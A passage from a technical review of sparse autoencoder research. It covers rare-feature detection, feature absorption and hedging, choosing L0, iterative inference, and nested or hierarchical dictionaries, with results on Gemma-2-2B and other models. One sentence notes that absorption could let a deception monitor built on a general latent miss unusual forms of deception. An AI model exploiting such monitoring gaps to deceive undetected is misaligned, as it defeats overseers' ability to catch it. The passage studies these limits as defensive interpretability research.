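As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. In the gradient, each token has a weight proportional to $e^{\,tL_i}$. Suppose a batch has 999 tokens with a loss of 1 and a single token, containing a rare feature, with a loss of 5:

| Tilt $t$ | Tilted loss | Weight of the rare token |
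|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 75% |
| 3 | 2.70 | 99% |

A moderate change in $t$ takes the rare token from having almost no influence to having nearly all of it. Muhamed and colleagues trained with a tilt of one billion on a very small language model, using 64 latents and batches of 64. At that tilt, only the worst example in each batch affects the update. The tilted dictionary had a lower error on rare tokens and a lower maximum error, but a slightly higher average error. Its decoder directions were also more spread out.

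When Muhamed and colleagues applied a tilt to the specialised physics autoencoders, the dictionaries covered more rare words but the latents also fired more broadly, which they describe as trading precision for recall. This may suit an alarm that triggers further investigation, but not an attempt to change one behaviour without affecting others.

The method's weakness is that it favours tokens with high loss, whether or not they contain a rare feature. Unusually long activation vectors, noise and poorly represented common features can all raise a token's loss. A weak rare feature may not raise the loss enough for its tokens to gain any weight. Large tilts can also make training slow and numerically unstable. Someone with labels for the rare cases can give those cases more weight without relying on the loss to identify them.

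### Telling a rare feature from a rare artefact

A latent that rarely fires doesn't necessarily represent a rare feature. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* reports on an autoencoder with 16,384 latents, trained on a one-layer language model. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one input in 10,000. Of these rare latents, 97.5% had an encoder pattern with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average, so they were detecting nearly the same thing. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired at once. Their decoder directions, however, were quite different from one another.

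The author then trained a second autoencoder from a different random start. It produced a similar group with almost the same shared direction (cosine similarity 0.96). The group therefore passed the usual check for artefacts, which is whether a result recurs across random seeds. When the author prevented the encoder patterns from using that direction, a new group formed around another.

A commenter on the post suggested that these latents were dying. The sparsity penalty pushes a useless latent to fire as seldom as possible, which it can do by moving its encoder pattern to a direction where nearly all the data lies on one side. That direction depends on the data, not on the random start, so it would recur across seeds, but nothing would push the decoder directions together. The explanation is plausible, but it predicts that such latents fire less and less often, whereas the author saw their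 firing rates drift upwards late in training.

Whatever the cause, computing the similarity between the encoder patterns of all rare latents would expose this group immediately. A builder should also check how often these latents fire on the same inputs. Real rare features should mostly have different patterns and fire on different inputs.

Removing the whole group of latents lowered the replication's reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%, but removing genuine rare features would also have little effect on an average, because $p\,m^2$ is small for them. A better measure is how much removing a latent increases the error on the inputs where it fires. If the error doesn't increase even there, the latent probably isn't representing anything.

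A check across seeds is more informative if it compares both the latents' decoder directions and the inputs on which they fire. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to a given latent's direction, so a match of 0.8 is very unlikely to be chance. A failure to match is harder to interpret, because a real feature with 40 examples in the training data may appear in only one run out of three.

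Changing the training data or the width of the dictionary makes the check stronger, since an artefact of one dataset is less likely to appear with another. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that autoencoders of increasing size, trained on two large embedding models, recovered a growing set of stable features, and that some features recurred across training datasets and across models. For the rarest latents, a builder can also search for new text that should contain the supposed feature and test whether the latent fires on it.

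## Keeping apart features that fire together

A dictionary can have a latent for every rare feature and still fail to separate features that tend to fire on the same inputs. One latent may represent a mixture of two features, or fail to fire because a related latent has fired in its place. Whether training can separate two features depends first on how often they fire together and how often each fires alone.

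### Counting joint occurrences

The joint firing probability $p_{ij}$ of features $i$ and $j$ is the share of inputs on which both fire. Lift compares it with what chance predicts:

$$\text{lift}_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}$$

Independent features have a lift of 1. If two of them each fire on one token in a thousand, they fire together about 50 times in 50 million tokens. Each fires 50,000 times in total, so the count changes with lift as follows:

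| Lift | Tokens with both features | Share of each feature's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 50 | 0.1% |
| 11 | 550 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 100% |

These two features would have a correlation coefficient of only 0.01, even though their lift is 11. Lift can't exceed one divided by the higher of the two firing probabilities, so a latent that fires on half of all tokens has a lift of at most 2 with any other latent.

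Lift is unreliable when counts are small. If 50 joint occurrences are expected by chance, the actual number typically varies by about 7, so a measured lift between 0.7 and 1.3 is compatible with independence. Two independent features that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire together an average of 0.5 times in 50 million tokens. If all 16,384 latents in a dictionary were that rare and fired independently, about 1.9 million of the 134 million pairs would fire together at least three times, giving a measured lift of 6 or more. Any list of high-lift pairs should therefore include each pair's joint count.

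At the maximum lift, the two features always fire together, and reconstruction alone can't separate them. If both have strength $a$, every activation that contains them includes $a(v_i + v_j)$. Any two directions with the same sum reproduce it equally well, and a sparsity penalty favours a single latent for the sum. If the strengths vary separately, the activations spread out between the two directions, but they reveal those directions only if each strength sometimes falls close to zero, so that the other feature fires almost alone. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general requirement from dictionary learning theory that the data must be sparse and contain varied combinations of features.

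### Absorption

Often only one of the two features ever fires alone. "Short" implies "starts with S", so a model's activations contain the parent feature alone or the parent with the child, but never the child alone. Let $p$ and $c$ be the directions of parent and child, perpendicular and of length one, and let both fire with strength 1. The correct dictionary represents $p + c$ with two latents, each at strength 1. A dictionary that replaces the child's direction with the merged direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only one:

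$$p + c = 1 \cdot p + 1 \cdot c = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The number of active latents falls from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while the reconstruction stays perfect. When the parent fires alone, both dictionaries use the same single latent. The merged dictionary is therefore never worse and sometimes has a lower penalty, so training with a sparsity penalty favors merging. With TopK, a merged latent frees one of the $k$ places.

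An ordinary encoder can easily produce this code. If the parent latent's pattern is $p - c$, its output is 1 when the parent is alone and 0 when the child is also present. The merged latent can use the pattern $\sqrt{2}\,c$, which outputs 0 in the first case and $\sqrt{2}$ in the second. The parent latent then stays off for some inputs that contain the parent feature, a failure called absorption.

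In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features could fire only alongside the common one, the autoencoder learned the merged solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

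In real activations, the relative strengths of parent and child vary, so one merged direction can't fit every case. If the merged latent's direction is $p + c$ and the input is $1.3p + c$, the parent latent can supply the missing $0.3p$. It then fires far more weakly than the parent's true strength, so a detector with a threshold might still miss the parent feature.

To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues used a task with known answers. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word and trained a logistic regression classifier for each letter on the activation at that word. They compared the classifiers with the most similar latents in Gemma Scope autoencoders, which had 16,000 or 65,000 latents. No autoencoder performed as well as the classifiers. Autoencoders with a low L0 tended to have precise latents that missed many cases. Latents in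 those with a high L0 caught more cases but gave more false positives.

One latent in layer 3 detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but on "short" a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S classifier, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S over other letters. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the latent that pointed along the classifier's direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect. This is strong evidence that the model was using the absorbed direction, at least for this word.

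They then measured how often this happens. Their absorption rate counts a word when the classifier gets it right, no latent for that letter fires, and one other latent accounts for most of the model's answer and points at least slightly along the classifier's direction. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it ignores cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also fails after layer 17, where the model has already copied the letter information to another token.

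Unlike the failures in the previous section, absorption leaves the rare child feature with a latent that fires when it should. But that latent's direction also includes the parent feature, so steering with it changes both. The parent's more general latent loses recall, so a monitor that relies on a general latent for deception could miss the unusual forms of deception that have their own latents.

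If labels are available, comparing a latent with a classifier can reveal absorption, as in the first-letter test. Without labels, a useful sign of absorption is a latent whose encoder pattern has a negative component along another latent's direction but whose decoder direction does not. Forcing each latent's encoder pattern to equal its decoder direction would rule out the $p - c$ pattern, but it would also remove the freedom that helps an encoder handle overlapping features. Narrower dictionaries, higher L0 and nested dictionaries all reduce absorption, but narrow dictionaries cause a different kind of mixing.

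### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

If a dictionary has too few latents, some features have none of their own. The latents for related features then absorb part of the missing features' directions. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging. The reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty, causes it.

Suppose one latent fires with strength 1 exactly when feature 1 does, and feature 2 has no latent. On inputs without feature 1, the decoder offset gives the lowest squared error when it equals the average activation, which is $P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\,v_2$. On inputs with feature 1, the offset plus the latent's direction should equal the average activation there, $v_1 + P(2 \mid 1)\,v_2$. Subtracting one from the other gives the latent's best direction, before rescaling to length one:

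$$d = v_1 + \big[P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\big]\,v_2 = v_1 + \frac{p_2\,(\text{lift}_{12} - 1)}{1 - p_1}\,v_2$$

The latent contains some of feature 2 whenever the lift differs from 1. This matches the experiments that Chanin and colleagues ran with two features and a single latent:

| Relationship | Feature 2 fires when 1 is on | Feature 2 fires when 1 is off | Predicted share of $v_2$ | Result |
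|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | None in the latent, but the offset contains $0.2\,v_2$ |
| 2 is a child of 1 | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | About a quarter |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | Positive with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | Negative at any penalty |

If the latent's strength can vary between inputs, the prediction for the child feature rises to 0.24, very close to the result. A strong L1 penalty prevents positive mixing when feature 2 can fire alone, because the mixed latent would then fire on extra inputs. A negative component never makes the latent fire more often, so the penalty doesn't discourage it.

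For a rare latent, $p_1$ is tiny and the formula's mixed-in share is about $p_2(\text{lift} - 1)$. A missing feature that fires on 20% of inputs with a lift of 2 contributes 0.2, while one that fires on 0.1% of inputs with a lift of 11 contributes only 0.01. Leaving a rare feature out of the dictionary therefore does little harm by itself, but poorly represented common activity can distort many latents, which is another reason to represent the background well.

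Hedging and absorption leave different traces in the weights. For the parent and child above, if the child fires on 20% of the parent's inputs, the patterns and directions are, apart from their scale:

| | Parent latent's encoder | Parent latent's decoder | Child latent's encoder | Child latent's decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $p$ | $p$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| Absorption | $p - c$ | $p$ | $c$ | $p + c$ |
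| Hedging | $p + 0.24c$ | $p + 0.24c$ | No latent | No latent |

To measure hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and trained it further. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same tokens. If an old latent had been hedging, a new latent for the missing feature should remove that feature from the old one. They therefore measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions.

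On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it never reached zero at any width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents. In one case, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 learned to detect links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction detected "rel", an HTML attribute that mainly appears in such links.

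Widening the dictionary is therefore the main way to reduce hedging, but it makes absorption worse. Nested dictionaries have the same tradeoff because their small inner levels behave like narrow dictionaries.

### Too few active latents

Even a dictionary with a latent for every feature mixes them if too few latents may be active at a time. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular features of strength 1, each with a latent, but the code allows only one active latent per input. Of the inputs that contain either feature, 10% contain both. With the correct dictionary, the code misses one feature on those inputs, so the average squared error is 0.1. Tilting each latent's direction towards the other feature by an angle $\theta$ changes the average to

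$$0.9\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

For small angles, tilting adds error that grows with $\theta^2$ on inputs with one feature and removes error that grows with $\theta$ on inputs with both, so a small tilt always reduces the overall error. The best angle is 6.3 degrees, where the error is 0.089. If half of the inputs contained both features, the best angle would be 32 degrees.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove a general version of this result. When L0 is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent moves away from it. They confirmed this with five features, two active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 1.8 learned latents that mixed features, even when training began at the correct dictionary. Each feature's latent gained positive components of the features positively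 correlated with it and negative components of those negatively correlated with it. Uncorrelated features stayed separate, unlike in the example above, perhaps because the decoder offset can absorb the effect of chance co-occurrence.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained sparse autoencoders at an L0 of 5, 11 and 18 on data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At 11, the autoencoder learned every feature. At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected. This mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions restricted to the same L0, so choosing between the two by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

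The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. Dictionaries that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 and went up to 11 still had many wrong ones. Starting above the final L0 and lowering it is therefore safer.

On real activations the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at the average similarity between decoder directions:

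$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

Latents that have absorbed parts of the same features point in more similar directions, so mixing raises the average similarity between latents. In the 50-feature data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing also worked best near that L0. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so they may be too sparse.

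The measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range. There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents on Gemma seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed, which would happen if that L0 were too high for some latents and too low for others. In the first-letter experiments by Chanin and colleagues, single latents were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. JumpReLU has an advantage here because each latent has its own threshold. On synthetic data, JumpReLU's L0 stayed close to the true value across a wide range of penalties.

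A dense path frees slots in the sparse code, so it should also reduce this kind of mixing. Anyone who adds one should therefore search for the best L0 again.

### Inferring which feature is present

Even with a correct dictionary, overlapping features make it hard to tell which of them are present in a given input. An ordinary autoencoder does this in one pass through its encoder. Classical sparse coding is slower because it solves a new optimisation problem for each input, but *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that it is more precise.

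Vafaii and colleagues, whose iterative design BeFOND appeared in the previous section, illustrate the problem with a wet lawn. Either rain or a sprinkler could have wet it, and each has a prior probability of 10%. Rain also wets the roof, but the sprinkler doesn't. If the roof then turns out to be wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the roof provides no direct evidence about the sprinkler. Statisticians call this explaining away.

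In their numerical version, rain adds 2 to the lawn's wetness and 3 to the roof's, while the sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn's only. Both readings contain random noise. The lawn reads 2 in both of these cases:

| Probability of sprinkler | Roof reads 1.5 (ambiguous) | Roof reads 3 (wet) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| BeFOND | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Best one-pass encoder found | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The one-pass encoder's average KL divergence from the exact probabilities, across all readings, was about two and a half times BeFOND's.

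BeFOND gives each latent a score $u_i$, which a logistic function $\sigma$ turns into a probability $r_i$. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the score changes at the rate

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = d_i^\top x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d_i\rVert^2 - \sum_{j \ne i} (d_i^\top d_j)\,r_j - \beta\,(u_i - u_{0,i})$$

The first two terms measure how well the latent alone fits the input, and the last pulls the score back towards its prior value $u_{0,i}$. The sum is the explaining-away term, which lowers a latent's score when other probable latents overlap with it. In the wet-roof case, the lawn reading and the prior give the sprinkler a score of −0.38, or a probability of 0.41. Rain has a probability of 0.97 and an overlap of 3.63 after adjusting for the noise, so it lowers the sprinkler's score to −3.9 and its probability to 0.02.

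Proposition 4.1 of the BeFOND paper gives a reason why a one-pass encoder can't reproduce this. Most such encoders compute each latent by applying a fixed function to a single weighted sum of the input, $w_i^\top x + b_i$. Suppose the features are on or off independently, the noise is normally distributed with variance 1, and at least one other feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to feature $i$'s. Then no choice of weights and function gives the exact probability that feature $i$ is on for every input.

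With two features, the proof is short. Let $L(x)$ be the log-odds that feature 1 is on. Its gradient, the direction in which the log-odds rise fastest, is

$$\nabla L(x) = v_1 + \big[\sigma(s_2(x) - v_1^\top v_2) - \sigma(s_2(x))\big]\,v_2$$

where $s_2(x)$ is the log-odds of feature 2 when feature 1 is off. The bracket depends on $x$ unless $v_1^\top v_2 = 0$, so the gradient points in different directions for different inputs. But any function of the single sum $w^\top x + b$ has a gradient that is always parallel to $w$.

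The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, gated encoders whose two paths share their directions, and BatchTopK and Matryoshka encoders with a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK, where each latent's output depends on how it ranks against the others. The proposition rules out only exact probabilities, so an encoder could still come close to them, especially where features overlap little.

Vafaii and colleagues tested the explaining-away term by removing it. They used the synthetic benchmark with 4,096 latents and reduced the number of dimensions to make the features overlap more. The term mattered more as overlap increased. At 256 dimensions, BeFOND's MCC was 0.28 with no interactions between latents and 0.69 with suppressive ones. When latents could only reinforce each other, almost the whole dictionary switched on and the MCC was again 0.28.

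This ablation used a single random seed. It also exaggerates the advantage over ordinary autoencoders, because BeFOND without interactions has to read each latent along its decoder direction, whereas a trained encoder can learn patterns that avoid some interference. At 256 dimensions, BatchTopK reached an MCC of 0.49, the L1 autoencoder 0.58, and Matching Pursuit, which picks latents step by step, 0.68. Iterative inference is not enough to produce a good dictionary, since the mean-field baseline is also iterative but scored only 0.47, with about 1,650 dead latents.

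Shi and colleagues report an argument that such inference may be of limited use for studying a network. A layer typically applies a linear map and then a simple nonlinear function to its input, so the network may be unable to use a feature that requires an iterative solver to recover.

### The dictionary as the bottleneck

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether better inference would fix an ordinary autoencoder. They generated artificial activations from known features and held some combinations out of training. For example, the training data might include features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but 1 and 3 would occur together only in the test. The task was to tell whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5. A classifier can do well in training by relying on feature 2, but this shortcut fails on the new combination. Two very rare features pose a similar problem, because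 they may never fire together in the training data.

With the true dictionary, an iterative solver called FISTA was right about 97% of the time on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features, so the activations contained enough information to recover the features. But when Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA on dictionaries learned by autoencoders, it did little better than the original encoders. Starting the solver from the encoder's output made no meaningful difference. The learned directions were too far from the true ones for better inference to help.

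This is consistent with the BeFOND ablation, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues changed the inference after training, when the dictionary was already fixed, whereas Vafaii and colleagues changed it during training, when the inferred codes determine how the dictionary is updated. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used FISTA during training. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the resulting dictionary's MCC rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 examples, while more data did not close the gap for autoencoders. The advantage disappeared at larger scales. With 5,000 features, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones, and FISTA recovered features about as badly as autoencoders did.

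The gains on language models are modest. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using codes from the FISTA-trained dictionary were right 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the figures were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%. None of these tasks held out combinations of concepts, so the results don't show whether the method handles new combinations in real text.

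### Clusters of latents that fire together

In trained autoencoders, many latents fire together far more often than chance predicts. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often latents fired together in dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 latents for GPT-2 Small, and in Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. They compared each pair's rate with $p_i\,p_j$, the chance rate used in the definition of lift. Many pairs fired together less often than this, and a smaller number more often.

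To find groups, they scored each pair of latents by its Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which either does. They then dropped weak links until no connected group had more than 200 latents. Jaccard similarity is highest for pairs that nearly always fire together. The pair with a lift of 11 in the first table would score only about 0.006, so this method would probably miss it and most other combinations of rare features.

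One cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. A central latent fires every time, and others distinguish "one of", "some of" and "all of". Intermediate phrases activate a mixture of these. "Many of" activates the "some of" latent more strongly than the "all of" latent, and "almost all of" does the reverse. The latents' relative strengths represent a quantity, which someone who read each latent separately would miss. Another cluster, in GPT-2 Small, tracks how far a character is from the start of the last part of a web address.

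These clusters could reflect how the model represents quantity, or how an autoencoder of a particular size divides a continuous range. Clarke and colleagues found that clusters became smaller and less common in wider dictionaries, which suggests that the autoencoder is at least partly responsible. A sparser dictionary for the same layer also separated the quantity phrases more sharply. But they also found a similar cluster in layer 18, so the pattern is not limited to one dictionary.

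A wider dictionary can produce fewer clusters without separating the features better. It may give the phrase "many of" its own latent, which removes the joint firing by merging the features, as absorption does. Narrower latents also fire less often, so their joint counts would fall even if their lift stayed the same.

With synthetic data, a builder can tell these cases apart by comparing the lift between two latents with the lift between the features they match. If the latents' lift is much lower, the dictionary probably fails to show real combinations. If it is much higher, the latents probably share a mixed-in feature. On a language model, human labels can serve the same purpose for concepts that people can mark in the text, such as a quantity phrase and a web address. But labels show only how often the concepts occur together in the text, and the model may represent a familiar combination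 as a single feature.

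## Adding levels and interaction terms

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a flat list of latents. Several designs add structure to represent hierarchy or interaction, which are easy to confuse. Hierarchy means that one feature is a kind of another, as a corgi is a kind of dog. Two features interact when together they contribute something that neither contributes alone.

If a parent feature has direction $p$ and its child has direction $c$, an input with both is $p + c$, which an ordinary decoder can reproduce with two latents. The dictionary merges them only because merging lowers the sparsity penalty, so a different loss or encoder may be enough to separate them. If features 1 and 2 interact, an input with both is $v_1 + v_2 + v_{12}$, where $v_{12}$ is an extra vector that appears only when they fire together. Two latents that correctly represent each feature alone cannot reproduce $v_{12}$.

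A latent for a combination of features doesn't prove that the features interact. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a dictionary may learn a single latent for "red triangle" simply because activating one latent instead of two makes the representation sparser.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, train several dictionaries of increasing size at once. Each one consists of the first $m$ latents of the full dictionary and has to reconstruct the activation by itself:

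$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b_{dec} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

The last term is the auxiliary loss for dead latents described earlier. For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

This discourages absorption. Suppose a parent and child feature are perpendicular, each with strength 1, and the small dictionary contains the parent's latent but only the large one contains the child's. If the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction, the parent's latent doesn't fire when both features are present. The small dictionary then reconstructs nothing, so its squared error is 2. If the parent's latent fires, the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the squared error on each such input, in every nested dictionary that contains the parent but not the child. These are exactly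 the inputs where absorption would reduce the number of active latents by one, so the protection against absorption is just as strong when the child is rare.

The small dictionary still hedges, as any narrow dictionary does. If the child is present on a share $q$ of the parent's inputs and the parent's latent always fires at strength 1, the best direction for that latent with two nested dictionaries is

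$$d = p + \frac{q}{2 - q}\, c$$

The mixed-in part is 0.11 at $q = 0.2$, compared with 0.2 for the small dictionary alone, and is negligible at $q = 0.001$.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK spread the same information over three. Matryoshka explained slightly less variance, 70% compared with 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that a latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" in a wider ordinary dictionary. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and had a separate one for "Lily".

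The benefit goes mainly to common parents. A latent among the first 2,048 contributes to all five reconstructions, while one among the last 34,816 contributes to only one. Missing a rare child in the last group therefore adds $p\,m^2$ to the total loss once, where $p$ is its firing probability and $m$ its strength, but missing a parent in the first group adds the parent's own $p\,m^2$ five times. Matryoshka detected rare features better than BatchTopK on the synthetic benchmark, but the two also differed in L0 and in how they handled dead latents.

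The order of the latents may not be stable either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that nested training doesn't guarantee the same important features across runs or sparsity levels.

Flat dictionaries can also learn parent latents. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary L1 autoencoders with 12,288 latents on the vision model DINOv2. At layer 36, they found 90 latents that each responded to several image classes and covered every class in a natural group, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Their measure counts whole classes, so it could overlook a latent that misses some images in a class. Still, finding general latents in a nested dictionary does not by itself show that the nesting produced them.

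### A small dictionary under each latent

Matryoshka changes the loss but doesn't record which latent is whose child. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the relationship into the network by attaching a small autoencoder to each top-level latent:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Big( f_j\, d_j + U_j\, D_j\, g_j(V_j x) \Big)$$

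For each active latent $j$, the matrix $V_j$ compresses the activation to a few numbers, usually four. $g_j$ uses these to select one of 16 sublatents, and $D_j$ and $U_j$ turn that sublatent into a correction to the parent's direction. A sublatent can fire only if its parent does, so the network skips the small autoencoders of inactive parents, which saves a lot of computation.

The design follows earlier findings that language models represent "corgi" as a "dog" vector plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The loss is the usual reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the error of the top level alone, so that top-level latents must be useful on their own. The loss also includes two small penalties that encourage sparsity and keep each latent's encoder pattern perpendicular to the other latents' directions.

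Muchane and colleagues trained a hierarchical dictionary on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in many languages. One top-level latent responded to marriage and had sublatents for divorce and engagement. Another represented the Bay Area and had a sublatent for Stanford. The hierarchical dictionary had lower reconstruction error and less absorption than a flat TopK dictionary with the same number of top-level latents. It also shared more latents between languages. When they translated 1,000 English passages into French and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token, the English and French sets differed by an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16, versus 9.8 for the flat dictionary.

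However, with $k = 32$ the hierarchical version activates 32 top-level latents and 32 sublatents, while the flat baseline appears to have had only 32 active latents in total. The hierarchical version also has more weights. A latent in a flat dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has $2 \times 2{,}304 = 4{,}608$ weights, and the small autoencoder attached to each top-level latent adds 18,560, which makes the whole model about five times as large. To match the size of a hierarchical model with 16,000 top-level latents, a flat dictionary would need about 80,000 latents. The extra capacity may therefore explain the lower reconstruction error and some of the other gains.

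The design has an advantage for rare children because a sublatent competes with only 15 siblings for a guaranteed place, whereas an ordinary latent must be among the $k$ strongest in the whole dictionary. But a parent with hundreds of rare children still has only 16 sublatents, which will probably go to the most common ones. A sublatent also can't fire when its parent latent fails to, so every false negative at the top level carries over to the level below.

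### Picking latents one at a time

Matching Pursuit, an older algorithm from sparse coding, leaves the decoder flat and changes the encoder. It starts with the residual $r = x - b_{dec}$ and repeats two steps:

$$j = \arg\max_i\; d_i^\top r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (d_j^\top r)\, d_j$$

Each step picks the latent whose direction $d_j$ best matches the residual $r$, then subtracts that latent's contribution. Because $d_j$ has length one, the new residual is perpendicular to $d_j$, and its squared length is smaller by $(d_j^\top r)^2$. The error therefore never rises from one step to the next. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts this with other designs, which don't guarantee it. A user can also run more steps on a difficult input without retraining.

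Subtracting a strong parent feature from the input can reveal a weak child feature. Suppose the input is $3p + c$, where $p$ is the parent and $c$ is the child, and an unrelated feature $u$ has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with $p$ and 0 with $c$. A one-pass encoder that takes the dot product of the input with each decoder direction gives 3 for $p$, 1.5 for $u$ and 1 for $c$. With two active latents, TopK would select $p$ and $u$ and miss $c$. Matching Pursuit selects $p$ first and subtracts it, which leaves $c$ as the residual. The score for $u$ is then zero, so $c$ is selected next. A trained one-pass encoder could learn a direction for $u$ that is orthogonal to $p$, but it would lose some accuracy elsewhere.

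*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) applies Matching Pursuit to features that are perpendicular across levels of a hierarchy but may overlap within a level. On such a synthetic tree, Matching Pursuit preserved both the separation between levels and the overlap between siblings, while the competing designs, including Matryoshka, did not. The tree closely matched the algorithm's assumptions, unlike the larger benchmark described earlier, where Matching Pursuit had the lowest F1 of five designs.

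The method doesn't remove the incentive for absorption either, since a merged latent saves one of a limited number of steps. It can therefore help detect a rare child that already has its own latent, but it does little to protect the parent.

### Training at several sparsity levels

HierarchicalTopK, which *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) introduces, trains one dictionary to work with any number of active latents up to $K$. In its simplest form, such a loss averages the error over all these settings:

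$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_k \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_k$ uses only the $k$ strongest latents on that input. Matryoshka's levels are fixed parts of the dictionary, but here the order changes with every input, so the name doesn't refer to a hierarchy of meanings.

This loss could make absorption worse. With $K = 2$, the correct dictionary reconstructs $p + c$ perfectly with two latents but has an error of 1 when limited to one. A dictionary with a merged latent for $p + c$ has no error in either case. Ordinary TopK training with $k = 2$ would give both dictionaries the same error.

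Weak rare features are also at a disadvantage, because if a rare feature's latent is the weakest of 64 active latents, leaving it out affects only one of the 64 reconstructions. The method is useful for changing L0 after training without keeping several dictionaries, but there is no clear reason to expect it to find rare children.

### What a flat dictionary misses when features interact

None of these four designs provides a general way to represent interactions. In a flat dictionary, the extra vector $v_{12}$ needs a latent of its own, which fires only when both features do. If that latent is missing, the average squared error rises by about

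$$p_{12}\,\lVert v_{12} \rVert^2$$

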